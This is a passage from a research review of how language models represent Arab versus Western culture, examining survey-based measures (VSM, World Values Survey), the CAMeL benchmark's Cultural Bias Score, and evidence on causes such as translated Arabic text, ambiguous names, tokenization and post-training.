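| 80 | 85 | 5 | 55 | 15 | 30 |

The model seems to describe Americans better with a constant of 0 or 50, and Arabs better with a constant of 80. But the difference between the personas is 30 whichever constant the researcher picks, because the same constant appears in both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The published difference is 40, and its constant also cancels if it is the same for both countries. The model therefore reproduces three-quarters of the published difference.

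This is why Asseri and Asseri compared differences between personas, not the scores themselves.

### Scores near the middle

A model's answers can also seem close to a country's even if the model has learned nothing about that country. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave the VSM to five American and five Chinese models, asking them to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries, in 20 languages. The models' average scores for all the countries were close together near the middle of nearly every dimension, while the human scores were much more spread out.

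A model that gave every country an individualism score of 50 would be 41 points off for the United States, whose published score is 91, but only 12 off for the Arab countries, at 38. It would appear to understand Arab culture better, even though it treated every country the same. Sukiennik and colleagues found a real case of this with India, which had the smallest difference from its published scores. They called the result incidental because India's culture is close to the global average.

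To correct for this, they divided each country's distance from the global average by the models' distance from that country's scores. A model that gave the global average for every country would get a ratio of 1. The United States had the highest ratio, 1.99, followed by Germany at 1.13. Fifteen of the 20 countries, including Egypt (0.80) and Indonesia (0.76), had ratios below 1, which means the global average was closer to their scores than the models' answers were.

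The constants affect these ratios and the finding that the scores lie near the middle, but not how tightly the countries cluster. Averaging ten models may exaggerate the clustering, since errors in opposite directions cancel out. Not every model underestimates national differences. In English, JEV's Saudi and American personas differed more on individualism than the published scores do.

### Does the VSM measure culture in people?

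Critics point out that the IBM employees surveyed for Hofstede's framework were mostly well-educated, well-paid men in office jobs, and object that the framework treats each nation as having a single, unchanging culture. *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (Gerlach and Eriksson, 2021) reviews these criticisms and tests three VSM 2013 scales on 22,863 people, mostly students, in 57 countries.

They used Cronbach's alpha to check whether the four questions behind each score measure the same thing. Alpha approaches 1 when answers to a scale's questions rise and fall together across countries, and researchers commonly require at least 0.70. The second column shows the correlation between countries' new and published scores.

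| Dimension | Cronbach's alpha | Correlation with published scores |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Power distance | −0.71 | 0.17 |
| Indulgence | 0.31 | 0.28 |

A negative alpha means the answers to a scale's questions tended to move in opposite directions. If real people's answers agree this poorly with the published scores, a model that reproduced those answers perfectly would also seem badly aligned. A mismatch on the VSM is therefore weak evidence that a model misrepresents a country.

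Hofstede answered earlier criticism of this kind by saying that the country scores were well established and that poorly matched samples might explain the bad results. In a 2013 article, he insisted that researchers compare only people who are alike in everything except nationality, such as employees in the same jobs. New studies should then reproduce the differences between countries, but not the published scores. Gerlach and Eriksson repeated their test on a more uniform group, female students aged 18 to 28, and all three alphas stayed below 0.40. They also cite a review of many replications that used various questionnaires and found national differences fairly similar to Hofstede's original ones, though less so over time. The general idea of national differences therefore has better support than the current questionnaire.

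Language models can't meet Hofstede's condition, since no human sample matches a model in everything but nationality. Researchers can match personas with one another, as Asseri and Asseri did, but the published scores come from people surveyed at other times with other versions of the questionnaire.

### National averages and translated questions

The World Values Survey does not rely on the constants or the IBM sample, but studies that reduce its answers to national averages lose information. If half a country strongly supports something and the other half strongly opposes it, the average is neutral. A model that always chooses the middle option would match that average perfectly, although nobody in the country holds that view. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) therefore compares models with social groups as well as countries, using survey data from 29 European countries and Israel.

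Averages also don't show which opinions go together. For example, people who want religion to play a stronger role in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how much such patterns in the models' answers differed from those in the survey. With the settings that brought Mistral's averages closest to Americans', its patterns differed from theirs by 1.62, while no two countries' patterns differed by more than 0.95. The model's averages were roughly right, but its answers did not resemble those of a population of Americans.

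Translation can change the question. *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports that the English World Values Survey asks about "having casual sex", while the Arabic version asks about sex outside a formal or marital relationship and the German version describes fleeting relationships with frequently changing partners. If a model disapproves more in Arabic than in English, it may be answering a different question. Models' answers about homosexuality, casual sex and sex before marriage also cannot be compared with Egyptian answers, because interviewers in Egypt did not ask about these topics.

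### Which findings survive?

Survey results are good evidence of a broad Western tilt. When a prompt doesn't mention a country, models' answers generally fit people in rich Western countries better than people elsewhere, and researchers have found this with different models, questions and measures of similarity. Much of the evidence comes from the World Values Survey and Pew, so the finding doesn't depend on Hofstede's framework. Survey results are much less reliable for judging which country a model is closest to, or which of two similar models is more Western.

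It is also still likely that naming a country usually moves a model's answers toward those of that country's people. Comparing the same model's answers to the same questions, with and without the country named, removes some of the effects of format. How close the answers get is less certain and varies by country.

The four models that AlKhamissi and colleagues tested matched Americans' survey answers better than Egyptians'. This finding is fairly reliable because the gap was wide and did not depend on a single wording of each question. Some of the models improved when prompted in Arabic, but these gains were much smaller and are less reliable, since a different translation might change the answers by as much.

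The VSM evidence supports fewer conclusions. JEV's Saudi and American personas differed in broadly the expected direction in all eight request set-ups. This is informative because the constants in the VSM scoring formulas cancel when two personas are compared. Absolute distances from published scores are not reliable evidence, and neither are Cao and colleagues' correlations, which were not statistically significant as published.

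## Do models trained only on Arabic still prefer Western content?

Models trained only on Arabic often give Western names, dishes and places a higher probability than Arab ones, even in sentences where only the Arab ones make sense. Naous and colleagues found that this happened in about half of their comparisons, slightly less often than with multilingual models. The results look more like a failure to use context than an active preference for the West, because the scores were almost the same when the sentences had no Arab context. Their test compares probabilities instead of using survey questions, so it avoids the problems with questionnaires but has other problems.

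### What CAMeL contains

The CAMeL benchmark consists of 20,368 items associated with Arab or Western culture, and 628 Arabic sentences with a blank where such an item would go. The items, called cultural entities, are people's names, food, drinks, clothing, cities, authors, places of worship and football clubs.

Naous and colleagues took many of the items from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Where Wikidata had too few, they searched an archive of Arabic web pages for phrases that usually come before an item, such as "sister named", and collected the next one or two words. Two native Arabic speakers then sorted the results by culture and discarded unsuitable ones. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

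The sentences come from real posts on X (formerly Twitter), with the original item replaced by a blank. In 250 of them, only an Arab item fits because the sentence refers to Arab culture. For example, one writer praises their own Arab cooking and says "today I made ___". The other 378 are neutral, such as a complaint that ___ tastes worse than any other food. About two-thirds of the Arab-context sentences are in dialect rather than Modern Standard Arabic, so they are closer to everyday writing than a translated survey.

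The study covered 16 models, six of them monolingual:

- **Arabic only, fill-in-the-blank:** AraBERT, a version of AraBERT with extra training on tweets, ARBERT, MARBERT and CAMeLBERT (which is older than the CAMeL benchmark, despite its name)
- **Arabic only, text-generating:** AraGPT2
- **Multilingual, fill-in-the-blank:** mBERT, XLM-R and GigaBERT (Arabic and English)
- **Multilingual, text-generating:** BLOOM, Jais, AceGPT, mT5, Aya, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

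### The Cultural Bias Score

The Cultural Bias Score (CBS) is the percentage of Arab–Western pairs in which the model gives the Western item the higher probability. For one sentence, the formula is

CBS = 100 / (N × M) × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[P(bⱼ) > P(aᵢ)]

where a₁ to a_N are the Arab items, b₁ to b_M are the Western items, and P is the probability that the model gives an item in the blank. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the comparison in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't.

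Suppose the sentence is about an Arab drink, and a model gives these invented probabilities to two Arab drinks, jallab and sahlab, and two Western ones, espresso and cider. Each cell shows the more probable drink in the pair.

| | Jallab (0.004) | Sahlab (0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Espresso (0.002) | Jallab | Espresso |
| Cider (0.0005) | Jallab | Sahlab |

The Western drink ranks higher in one of the four comparisons, so the score is 25%. In an Arab context the ideal score is 0%, because every Arab item should rank above every Western one. A score of 50% means that neither group generally ranks higher, which is reasonable for a neutral sentence. At 100%, the Western item always ranks higher.

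The score doesn't measure the size of the difference. If jallab's probability rose from 0.004 to 0.4, the score would still be 25%, even though the model would write "jallab" far more often. The score also doesn't account for words outside the two lists. If the model gave "tea" a probability of 0.5, it would often write that word, whatever the score.

Naous and colleagues compared 50 randomly chosen Arab items of each type with 50 Western ones, and averaged the results over five such samples. They scored names and clothing separately for men and women because Arabic verbs change with gender. This made ten categories, which counted equally in the final average. Fill-in-the-blank models received the whole sentence, but text-generating models received only the part before the blank, so the researchers reworded some sentences to put the Arab reference first.

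### Arabic-only and multilingual scores

The researchers scored 22 models, counting different versions of the same model separately, and 11 of them were Arabic-only. They could not score GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide its probabilities for arbitrary words. The table shows some of the average scores.

| Model | Trained only on Arabic? | Arab contexts | Neutral contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AraGPT2 (large) | Yes | 45.5% | 46.1% |
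| ARBERT | Yes | 46.4% | 48.2% |
| AraBERT (large) | Yes | 48.2% | 49.3% |
| MARBERT | Yes | 49.3% | 50.2% |
| CAMeLBERT | Yes | 57.1% | 60.3% |
| mT5 | No | 48.8% | 46.3% |
| Jais | No | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| XLM-R (large) | No | 54.0% | 55.8% |
| AceGPT | No | 60.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 62.5% | 60.9% |
| BLOOM | No | 63.5% | 61.7% |

In Arab contexts, the 11 Arabic-only versions averaged 51% and the 11 multilingual ones 55%, so training on Arabic alone still left the average far above the ideal of 0%. Naous and colleagues suggest this is because Arabic training text often discusses Western topics.

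The evidence that multilingual training makes the problem worse is weak. Most of the four-point gap comes from BLOOM, GPT-3.5 and AceGPT, and without those three the multilingual average falls to 52%. The three versions of CAMeLBERT all scored about 57%, higher than seven of the 11 multilingual versions. The models also differ in size, design and training text, and no two differ only in the number of languages they were trained on.

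Naous and colleagues also looked at how the fill-in-the-blank models represent items internally. Arab and Western items formed separate clusters in most of the Arabic-only models but were mixed in some multilingual ones. They measured the separation with an index that is lower when clusters are tighter and farther apart. It ranged from 3.2 to 4.4 for the Arabic-only models and was about 7 for XLM-R. But mBERT and the two versions of GigaBERT scored between 3.9 and 4.1, within the Arabic-only range, so training on several languages doesn't always cause the items to mix.

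Different tests of culture are not interchangeable. AceGPT has one of the strongest preferences for Western items in CAMeL, but when AlKhamissi and colleagues compared models with survey respondents, it had the smallest gap between how well it matched Americans and how well it matched Egyptians.

### A preference for the West, or indifference to context?

Six of the 11 Arabic-only versions scored below 50% in Arab contexts, meaning they ranked the Arab item higher more often than not. "Western preference" is therefore a misleading description of many of these results. On average, the Arabic-only versions favoured Arab dishes (a score of 44%), drinks (47%) and cities (47%), but they favoured Western clothing (57%) and churches over mosques (58%).

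The more serious failure is that Arab contexts made so little difference. A model that used the context would score near 50% in neutral sentences and much lower in Arab ones. All 11 Arabic-only versions scored lower in the Arab contexts, but only by 0.6 to 3.2 points. Among the multilingual versions, six scored slightly lower and five slightly higher. Scores varied by up to five points between samples, so a difference of one or two points for a single model could be due to chance.

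A model that ignored the sentence and ranked items mainly by how common they are would produce much the same pattern. The results for places of worship suggest that something like this affects the scores. One sentence describes praying in ___ during Ramadan and being captivated by the recitation of the Quran. On sentences of this kind, XLM-R large ranked the church above the mosque in 84% of comparisons. The model probably hadn't learned that people recite the Quran in churches. Most of the church names came from the web archive, while all the mosque names came from Wikidata, so the church names may simply be more common.

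Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoA*, reran CAMeL on newer models with a correction for this problem. They first measured how probable the model finds each item with no sentence before it, then subtracted that baseline:

score = log P(item | sentence) − log P(item)

Suppose espresso has a probability of 0.002 in the sentence and 0.001 without it, while sahlab has 0.001 in the sentence and 0.0001 without it. The sentence makes espresso twice as likely and sahlab ten times as likely. Sahlab therefore ranks higher by relative increase, although espresso is still the more probable word in the sentence.

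The four models below are all multilingual. The results are from before Lee and colleagues gave them any extra training.

| Model | Arab contexts | Neutral contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36.4% | 38.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.3% | 43.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.1% | 39.8% |

With the correction, every score is below 50%, so Arabic sentences generally raised the probability of Arab items more than that of Western ones. An explicit reference to Arab culture still made little difference, lowering Llama's score by 4.4 points, barely affecting Gemma's and slightly raising Mistral's. These results support the view that the models respond poorly to context, but give little evidence that they favour the West regardless of how common the items are.

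The original scores are still relevant after the correction. A model may name a Western dish simply because that dish is common in its training text, but the user still sees it. The corrected score measures what the sentence contributes, so the original score is closer to measuring what the user would see.

A model can avoid poor scores on the test. After Lee and colleagues trained Llama on pairs of Arab-context and neutral sentences, it scored 12.2% in Arab contexts and 52.3% in neutral ones when tested on sentences and items it had not seen in training.

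Scores also vary between languages in ways that are hard to explain by culture alone. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to nine Asian languages. When Lee and colleagues tested the untrained Llama on the Vietnamese part, it scored 19.7% in neutral contexts, compared with 49.4% in Korean. The gap could mean that Llama strongly favours Vietnamese culture over Western culture while having no preference between Korean and Western culture, but it seems at least as likely to come from a difference in the word lists.

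The question is hard to answer partly because researchers don't always define bias precisely. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) points out that Naous and Xu, who use the same score in their follow-up study, illustrate "cultural bias" with examples but never define it concretely. The models are clearly biased if that means ranking the wrong item higher in an Arab context, but the evidence is much weaker if it means favouring Western culture whatever the context.

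### Examples worked better than labels

Naous and colleagues tried two ways of pointing models toward Arab culture. Putting the label "[Arab]" before the sentence had little effect. Putting a few Arab items of the right type before it, such as Arab dishes before a sentence about food, lowered most models' scores, even though the examples never included the item being scored.

Longer instructions were no more effective than the label. Lee and colleagues told models they were a person with the relevant cultural background, and in a second version also asked them to think about how that culture differs from Western ones. Averaged over Arabic and the nine Asian languages, Llama's score in culture-specific contexts was 36.4% without an instruction, 36.2% with the first and 36.9% with the second. Llama was a base model, which may explain why it didn't follow instructions well, but the instruction-tuned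 Qwen3 hardly changed either.

Naming a country had a much larger effect in the survey studies. Those studies mostly asked chat models what people in a country think, so the instruction to answer as a Jordanian was directly relevant. In CAMeL, the models had to continue a post that already contained an Arab reference they had failed to use. A second reference of the same kind may not add much information.

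### Stories about Arab and Western characters

The score doesn't measure how a model portrays people, so Naous and colleagues also had text-generating models write stories. For each personal name in CAMeL, they asked in Arabic for a story about a character with that name. Only the name changed, so consistent differences between stories with Arab names and stories with Western names must come from what the models associate with the names.

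They then counted the adjectives in each group of stories and calculated an odds ratio for each one:

odds ratio = (odds of the adjective in Western stories) / (odds of the adjective in Arab stories)

The odds are the adjective's count divided by the combined count of all other adjectives. If "poor" made up 10 of 1,000 adjectives in the Western stories and 40 of 1,000 in the Arab stories, the odds ratio would be (10/990) / (40/960), or about 0.24. A ratio below 1 means the adjective is more typical of the Arab stories.

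The researchers picked out adjectives that matched known stereotypes from the 50 with the highest ratios and the 50 with the lowest. "Poor" was typical of the Arab stories across models, for both men and women, as were words suggesting traditionalism. The Western stories had more words for likeable or high-status people, and "wealthy" was more common in those about men. The researchers also read the stories and found that many Arab characters were "born into a poor and modest family", an opening that was less common for Western characters.

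This is good evidence that the language of the stories differed, but it doesn't show how many of the Arab characters were poor. The researchers looked only at adjectives and chose the stereotypical ones from the extremes of the list. Some of the associations were favourable, such as "generous" for Arab women.

Newer models seem to associate Arab names only weakly with poverty when they rate people instead of writing about them. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that 15 of 19 models rated people with Arab names as more likely to be poor, but the average difference was only 0.012 and was statistically significant in just one model. Seventeen of the models rated them as more intelligent, by a larger average of 0.038. A model that gives nearly equal ratings could still write stereotyped stories, because only a story requires it to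 make up a character's background.

Other stereotypes remain strong in text that newer models write. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) examined debates that models wrote in several languages and counted how often they linked each group to negative themes. The models linked terrorism to Arabs more than 80% of the time in 27 of 28 combinations of model and language, when an even split between groups would have given 20%. The exception was GPT-4o in Arabic, at 78.5%, so using Arabic barely reduced the stereotype. The models almost never linked Western people to these negative themes. A debate about terrorism invites stereotypes more directly than a request for a story does, so these percentages don't show how often such content would appear in ordinary use.

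### Recognising names and judging sentiment

Naous and colleagues also tested whether Arab items cause more errors in two routine language-processing tasks. They built two test sets from the same Arab-context sentences, filling the blanks with 50 Arab items in one set and 50 Western items in the other.

The first task was to find the names of people and places in a sentence. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of marked names that are correct, and recall (R), the share of actual names that the model finds:

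F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that finds 60 of 100 place names and also marks 20 other words by mistake has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60, so its F1 is 0.67, or 67 on a scale of 100.

Most models recognised Western names and places better than Arab ones, even though the sentences were about Arab settings, where a Western city is out of place. The gap was around 5 points for people's names and up to 20 for places. Naous and Xu later found a 29-point gap for places with ARBERT, so training only on Arabic does not prevent the problem. These gaps are easier to interpret than the Cultural Bias Score because each name in a sentence has a correct label.

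In the second task, the models classified about 12,000 sentences in each set as positive, negative or neutral. F1 scores were almost the same for the two sets, but nearly all the models were more likely to wrongly label a sentence negative when it contained an Arab item. There was no clear pattern in sentences wrongly labelled positive. A company that used such a model to sort customer comments could therefore overcount complaints about Arab products or places.

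### What newer models write when they choose freely

Few studies have applied CAMeL to the most capable recent models, partly because the Cultural Bias Score needs a probability for every item on the list. Naous and Xu scored several newer open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 and a 30-billion-parameter version of Jais, and found that the models generally adapted to Arab contexts better in English than in Arabic.

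For models that don't reveal these probabilities, researchers can judge the finished answers. In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o respond to CAMeL's 378 neutral sentences and asked two other models whether each response leaned toward a particular culture.

| Judge | No cultural leaning | Middle Eastern | Western | Other |
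|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 327 | 33 | 17 | 1 |
| GLM4 | 374 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 classified 87% of the responses as having no cultural leaning, and the rest more often as Middle Eastern than Western. This differs from the Cultural Bias Score's results for neutral contexts partly because the score compares only items that belong to one culture or the other, while a model writing freely can mention rice or coffee, which fit almost anywhere.

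The two judges disagreed considerably about how many responses had a leaning, and GLM4 was so lenient that its verdicts are not very informative. Tan and colleagues also left out the 250 Arab-context sentences, so their results don't show whether GPT-4o would have chosen an Arab dish when the sentence required one.

*Technical vs Cultural* compares two Arabic-centred models, Fanar and Falcon 3, with the general-purpose models Claude Opus, GPT-5 and Llama on 45 Arabic prompts. The general-purpose models were stronger on technical accuracy, while the Arabic-centred ones were competitive on cultural context and language quality. The study can't establish which kind of model handles Arab culture better, because it used so few prompts and some were about mathematics or safety. None of the models was monolingual, so the evidence on Arabic-only training still comes from older models, all with fewer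 than a billion parameters.

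## Why do Arabic text and Arabic models carry a Western tilt?

Researchers have proposed several causes for the Western tilt, some with much stronger evidence than others. Experiments show that post-training can change the values a model expresses. Comparisons of the same items in Arabic and English suggest that models recognise Arab names less well in Arabic, partly because many of those names are also ordinary Arabic words. Western and translated content in Arabic training text is also a plausible cause, but so far researchers have only inferred this from what the text contains.

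### Western content in Arabic training text

To find out which sources of Arabic text contain the most Western content, Naous and colleagues trained a separate 4-gram model on each of six Arabic text collections. A 4-gram model is essentially a table of counts. It estimates the probability of a word from the three words before it:

P(word | previous three words) = count(all four words) / count(previous three words)

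Suppose "dinner we made" occurs 200 times in a collection, followed by "lasagna" six times and "kabsa" twice. The model gives lasagna a probability of 0.03 and kabsa 0.01, so the Western dish ranks higher. Because such a model only counts word sequences, its rankings reflect the collection's contents fairly directly.

Naous and colleagues used their Arab-context sentences to calculate each 4-gram model's Cultural Bias Score, the percentage of Arab–Western pairs in which the Western item ranks higher. Arabic Wikipedia had the highest score, which they attribute to its many articles on Western subjects. A collection of international news, almost half of it from outlets such as the BBC, CNN and Reuters, had the second-highest score, followed by a general collection of web pages. Two collections of local Arab news and one of 60 million tweets had the lowest scores.

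The test may have favoured the tweets, because the test sentences also came from X. The scores may also depend on how often a collection mentions the items at all. Naous and colleagues did not use smoothing, which gives unseen word sequences a small probability. If neither item in a pair ever follows the words before the blank, both can get a probability of zero, and the score counts a tie as a win for the Arab item.

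In the same study, models trained on tweets did not consistently have lower scores, which would have indicated a weaker Western tilt. Extra training on tweets raised the smaller AraBERT's score in Arab contexts by about one point and lowered the larger one's by nearly two. MARBERT, which was trained on tweets, scored about three points higher than ARBERT, a model of the same size. The 4-gram results are good evidence about the text, but they don't show that replacing Wikipedia with tweets would produce a less Western model.

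### Translated pages and English-like sentences

Naous and colleagues suggest that machine translation explains part of the Western content in their Arabic web collection. They cite Thompson and colleagues' finding that a large share of web text is machine-translated. An Arabic page translated from English may well discuss American food or British football. But Naous and colleagues did not measure how much of their collection was translated, or compare translated pages with original ones.

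The Egyptian Arabic edition of Wikipedia provides direct evidence of mass translation from English. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (Alshahrani, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few users produced more than a million of the edition's roughly 1.6 million articles by running English text through templates and Google Translate, without checking the results. One user had created 88.57% of the edition's articles. Elsewhere, the paper puts the translated share at 42.72%, or about 690,000 articles, so the exact scale is uncertain.

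Naous and colleagues analysed the main Arabic Wikipedia, which is separate from the Egyptian edition. Bots had created 29.31% of the main edition's articles, but those articles were not necessarily translated. Egyptian Wikipedia has many articles but fairly little text. After Alshahrani and colleagues excluded articles of under 50 words, it contained 74 million words, compared with 265 million in the main edition.

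Translation could also leave more pronouns in Arabic text. Arabic verbs change with the subject, so writers often omit the pronoun "I", which English almost always requires. If models learned Western content from translated text, a sentence that keeps the pronoun might resemble that text and so raise the probability of Western items. Naous and colleagues tested this by removing "I" from their neutral sentences wherever they could.

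The Cultural Bias Score fell for 16 of the 21 model versions, but mostly by less than one point. The largest fall, 3.9 points for the multilingual model BLOOM, is doubtful. BLOOM's scores for individual categories elsewhere in the paper imply a starting score of 62.1%, not the published 65.6%, which would reduce the fall to about 0.4 points. Without BLOOM, the multilingual models' average fall was under 0.1 points. Only the pronoun changed in this experiment, so the results suggest that this feature of English-like grammar hardly matters.

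### The same items in Arabic and English

If the tilt came only from models knowing too little about Arab culture, it should be about as strong in English as in Arabic. Naous and Xu tested this with CAMeL-2, a set of 58,086 names, dishes, places and other items, each in both languages. They took the new items mainly from Wikipedia and the public map database OpenStreetMap. They also translated the 250 original Arab-context sentences into English and added 117 longer passages from X, in both languages.

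In nearly every category, models ranked Western items above Arab ones less often in English than in Arabic. The Cultural Bias Score for names and places fell to between 15% and 30% in some models. Food and drink remained difficult in both languages.

In another test, Naous and Xu inserted an item into one of the longer passages and asked models to extract it, for example by naming the town a delegation came from. The table shows how often Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, answered correctly. The gap is its accuracy on Western items minus its accuracy on Arab ones, in percentage points.

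| Item | Arab items, in Arabic | Western items, in Arabic | Gap in Arabic | Gap in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.66% | 95.59% | 14.93 | 1.31 |
| Women's names | 63.38% | 77.39% | 14.01 | −0.72 |
| Football clubs | 68.58% | 79.01% | 10.43 | 3.25 |
| Men's names | 75.45% | 76.23% | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Food | 84.08% | 84.71% | 0.63 | 2.37 |
| Places of worship | 82.49% | 82.98% | 0.49 | −0.83 |
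| Authors | 92.62% | 90.28% | −2.34 | 0.17 |
| Drinks | 82.65% | 78.19% | −4.46 | −1.43 |

Models handled Western items better than Arab ones by an average of 4.3 points in Arabic and 0.6 in English, but the Arabic gap comes almost entirely from places, women's names and football clubs. In Arabic, Llama was better at finding Arab drinks and authors than Western ones.

The English gaps may also be small partly because the English task was so easy. Llama found 98.58% of Arab places and 99.89% of Western ones in English, which leaves little room for a gap. It missed Arab places about 13 times as often as Western ones in English, but only about four times as often in Arabic. However, an easy English test can't explain the whole difference, because XLM-R, an older multilingual model, did less well on a similar English task and its gap for places was still much smaller in English (6 points) than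 in Arabic (27 points).

### When a name is also an ordinary word

To find out why Arabic was harder, Naous and Xu counted how often each item appeared in a large public collection of web text, as a substitute for the models' undisclosed training data. Accuracy was highest for items that appeared roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times and fell for those that appeared more than a million times, even though models usually learn more about things they see often. The fall was much steeper in Arabic than in English. Naous and Xu found that many of the most frequent Arab items were also ordinary words with other meanings.

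For example, the name of the rice dish maqluba is also an Arabic adjective meaning "flipped". Naous and Xu show a model that extracts the dish from an English passage but misses it in the Arabic version. When lasagna replaces maqluba, the model finds it in both. Neither "maqluba" in English text nor the borrowed word for lasagna in Arabic text has a second meaning. But when "maqluba" appears in Arabic, a model has to infer from context whether it refers to food, and much of what the model learned about the word may come from sentences about flipped things.

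Naous and Xu measured how common this is by checking whether the 100 most frequent names in each language appeared as nouns, adjectives, verbs or something else. They summarised the results with entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of a word's uses that belong to each part of speech. A word that is always a noun has an entropy of 0 bits, and one used equally often as a noun and an adjective has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy was 0.799 bits for Arabic names and 0.104 bits for English ones. Capital letters explain some of this difference, because they distinguish the name Mark from the verb "mark", and Arabic has no capitals. Removing the capitals raised the English figure to 0.267 bits, still well below the Arabic one.

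A closer test used the 100 most frequent place names in each Arab country and a dictionary to find those with another meaning. The largest models barely reached 70% accuracy on these ambiguous names, while most models were close to 90% on the unambiguous ones. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% for countries where many names are ambiguous. It did best on the Comoros, whose place names come from Comorian and have few other meanings in Arabic. Its accuracy on Western places was near 90% for every country, and the problem with Arab places disappeared in English.

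This is strong evidence that ambiguity contributes to the gap, though Naous and Xu didn't change a word's meanings or retrain a model. A useful further test would use Western names that match Arabic words, such as "Ben", which in Arabic script can also mean "son of" or ground coffee. If ambiguity is the cause, models should have trouble with these names too. Naous and Xu mention such cases but did not test them.

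### Shared script and one-token words

Ambiguity can also come from other languages written in Arabic script, such as Farsi, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish, because a multilingual model may have seen the same string of letters with an unrelated meaning. Naous and Xu give the example of the Moroccan town Ouezzane, whose name in Arabic script matches a Farsi word for "weight". Accuracy generally fell as Arab items became more frequent in text from these other languages. The effect was clearest for places and food and weaker for people's names, perhaps because speakers of those languages use many of the same names.

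These counts don't isolate the effect of the other languages. Farsi and Urdu have borrowed many Arabic words, so an item common in those languages may also be an ordinary word in Arabic. Other languages also can't explain the large gap for places in ARBERT, which was trained only on Arabic.

Tokenization is another possible cause. A tokenizer usually builds its vocabulary by merging letters that often occur together, so a common word becomes a single token while a rare one is split into several. If maqluba is one token, the model starts from the same unit whether the word means the dish or "flipped". Naous and Xu found that models did worst on place names stored as one token, especially ambiguous ones, and better on names split into several. The problem was clearest in ARBERT, whose vocabulary has about 93,000 Arabic tokens. Across models, accuracy on one-token place names was highest with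 medium-sized Arabic vocabularies and much lower with very large ones.

The models also differ in size and training text, and frequent words are more likely both to be single tokens and to be ambiguous. To isolate the effect of tokenization, researchers would have to train the same model with different tokenizers. The earlier Cultural Bias Scores also weren't consistently worse for models with bigger Arabic vocabularies. The eight model versions with at least 60,000 Arabic word pieces averaged 48.6% in Arab contexts, compared with 54.7% for the 13 others with known vocabulary sizes. AceGPT had only 54 Arabic word pieces and one of the highest scores. Tokenization may make Arab places harder for a model to recognise without making it more likely to suggest Western ones.

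Features of Arabic can't explain the whole tilt, because it also appears in languages such as Chinese, Korean and Hindi. Naous and colleagues tested four newer model families on Camellia, a version of their benchmark for nine Asian languages. The models ranked the Western item above the Asian one in 30% to 40% of comparisons, even when only the Asian one fitted. Ambiguous words also don't explain the stories about poor Arab characters, and Naous and Xu leave the origin of this association with poverty to future research.

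### What post-training changes

Post-training could also add a tilt. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared models before and after this stage, using 245 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in seven countries had answered. The table shows, in percentage points, how much closer Llama 2's answers were to Americans' answers than to those of people in each of three other countries. A negative number means the model's answers were closer to the other country's.

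| Compared with | Base model | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other models tested changed in similar ways, but their similarity to German and Australian opinion didn't change significantly relative to their similarity to American opinion. Because each tuned model started from the base model it was compared with, something in post-training must have produced the change. The cause need not have been a preference for American views, because base models often handle multiple-choice questions poorly, and a model that spreads its probability over all the options won't closely match any country.

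Improving a model's Arabic also didn't bring its opinions closer to Arab ones. Tülu 2, one of the tuned models, got better at reading comprehension in all nine languages tested, including Arabic, but its opinions moved closer to those of Americans relative to those of Jordanians.

Ryan and colleagues also examined a reward model, which scores responses during training so that a language model learns to produce higher-scoring ones. They took 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. Its ranking closely matched Americans' opinions of foreign countries in a 2017 Gallup poll (a rank correlation of 0.93). But Starling, the language model trained with it, did not end up with this ranking, and stayed close to other models built on the same base model, Mistral 7B. On subjects that post-training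 doesn't cover, a model's associations may therefore come mostly from its initial training text.

Because Ryan and colleagues used models that others had released, they couldn't change one part of the training at a time. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this by post-training Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models themselves. They asked the models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral. When they trained a small Llama model on example answers from real ChatGPT conversations, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. When they used machine-written examples instead, the probability of a neutral answer rose by one point and that of a supportive answer by 15.

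Only the examples differed between these runs, so this is experimental evidence that example answers shape a model's values. Later training on preferences between pairs of responses usually changed the values less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the preferred and rejected responses expressing similar values. When they built pairs in which the two responses expressed clearly different values, preference training could change the model's values too. They didn't compare the models with national populations, so the study shows only that a cultural tilt could arise this way.

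Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, also found that the largest change came from training on example answers. Ziaei had successive versions of Llama 3.1 70B answer World Values Survey questions as people from 12 countries, and calculated

dispersion retention = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers

A score of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as real people's. The base model scored 1.22, and training on example answers reduced this to 0.59, while accuracy rose by only 0.9 percentage points. Later training stages left the score at about 0.6, and a gap opened between WEIRD and other countries. The base model needed a differently formatted prompt, which could account for part of the first drop. A model whose answers vary less is more likely to attribute the same stereotyped opinion to everyone in a country.

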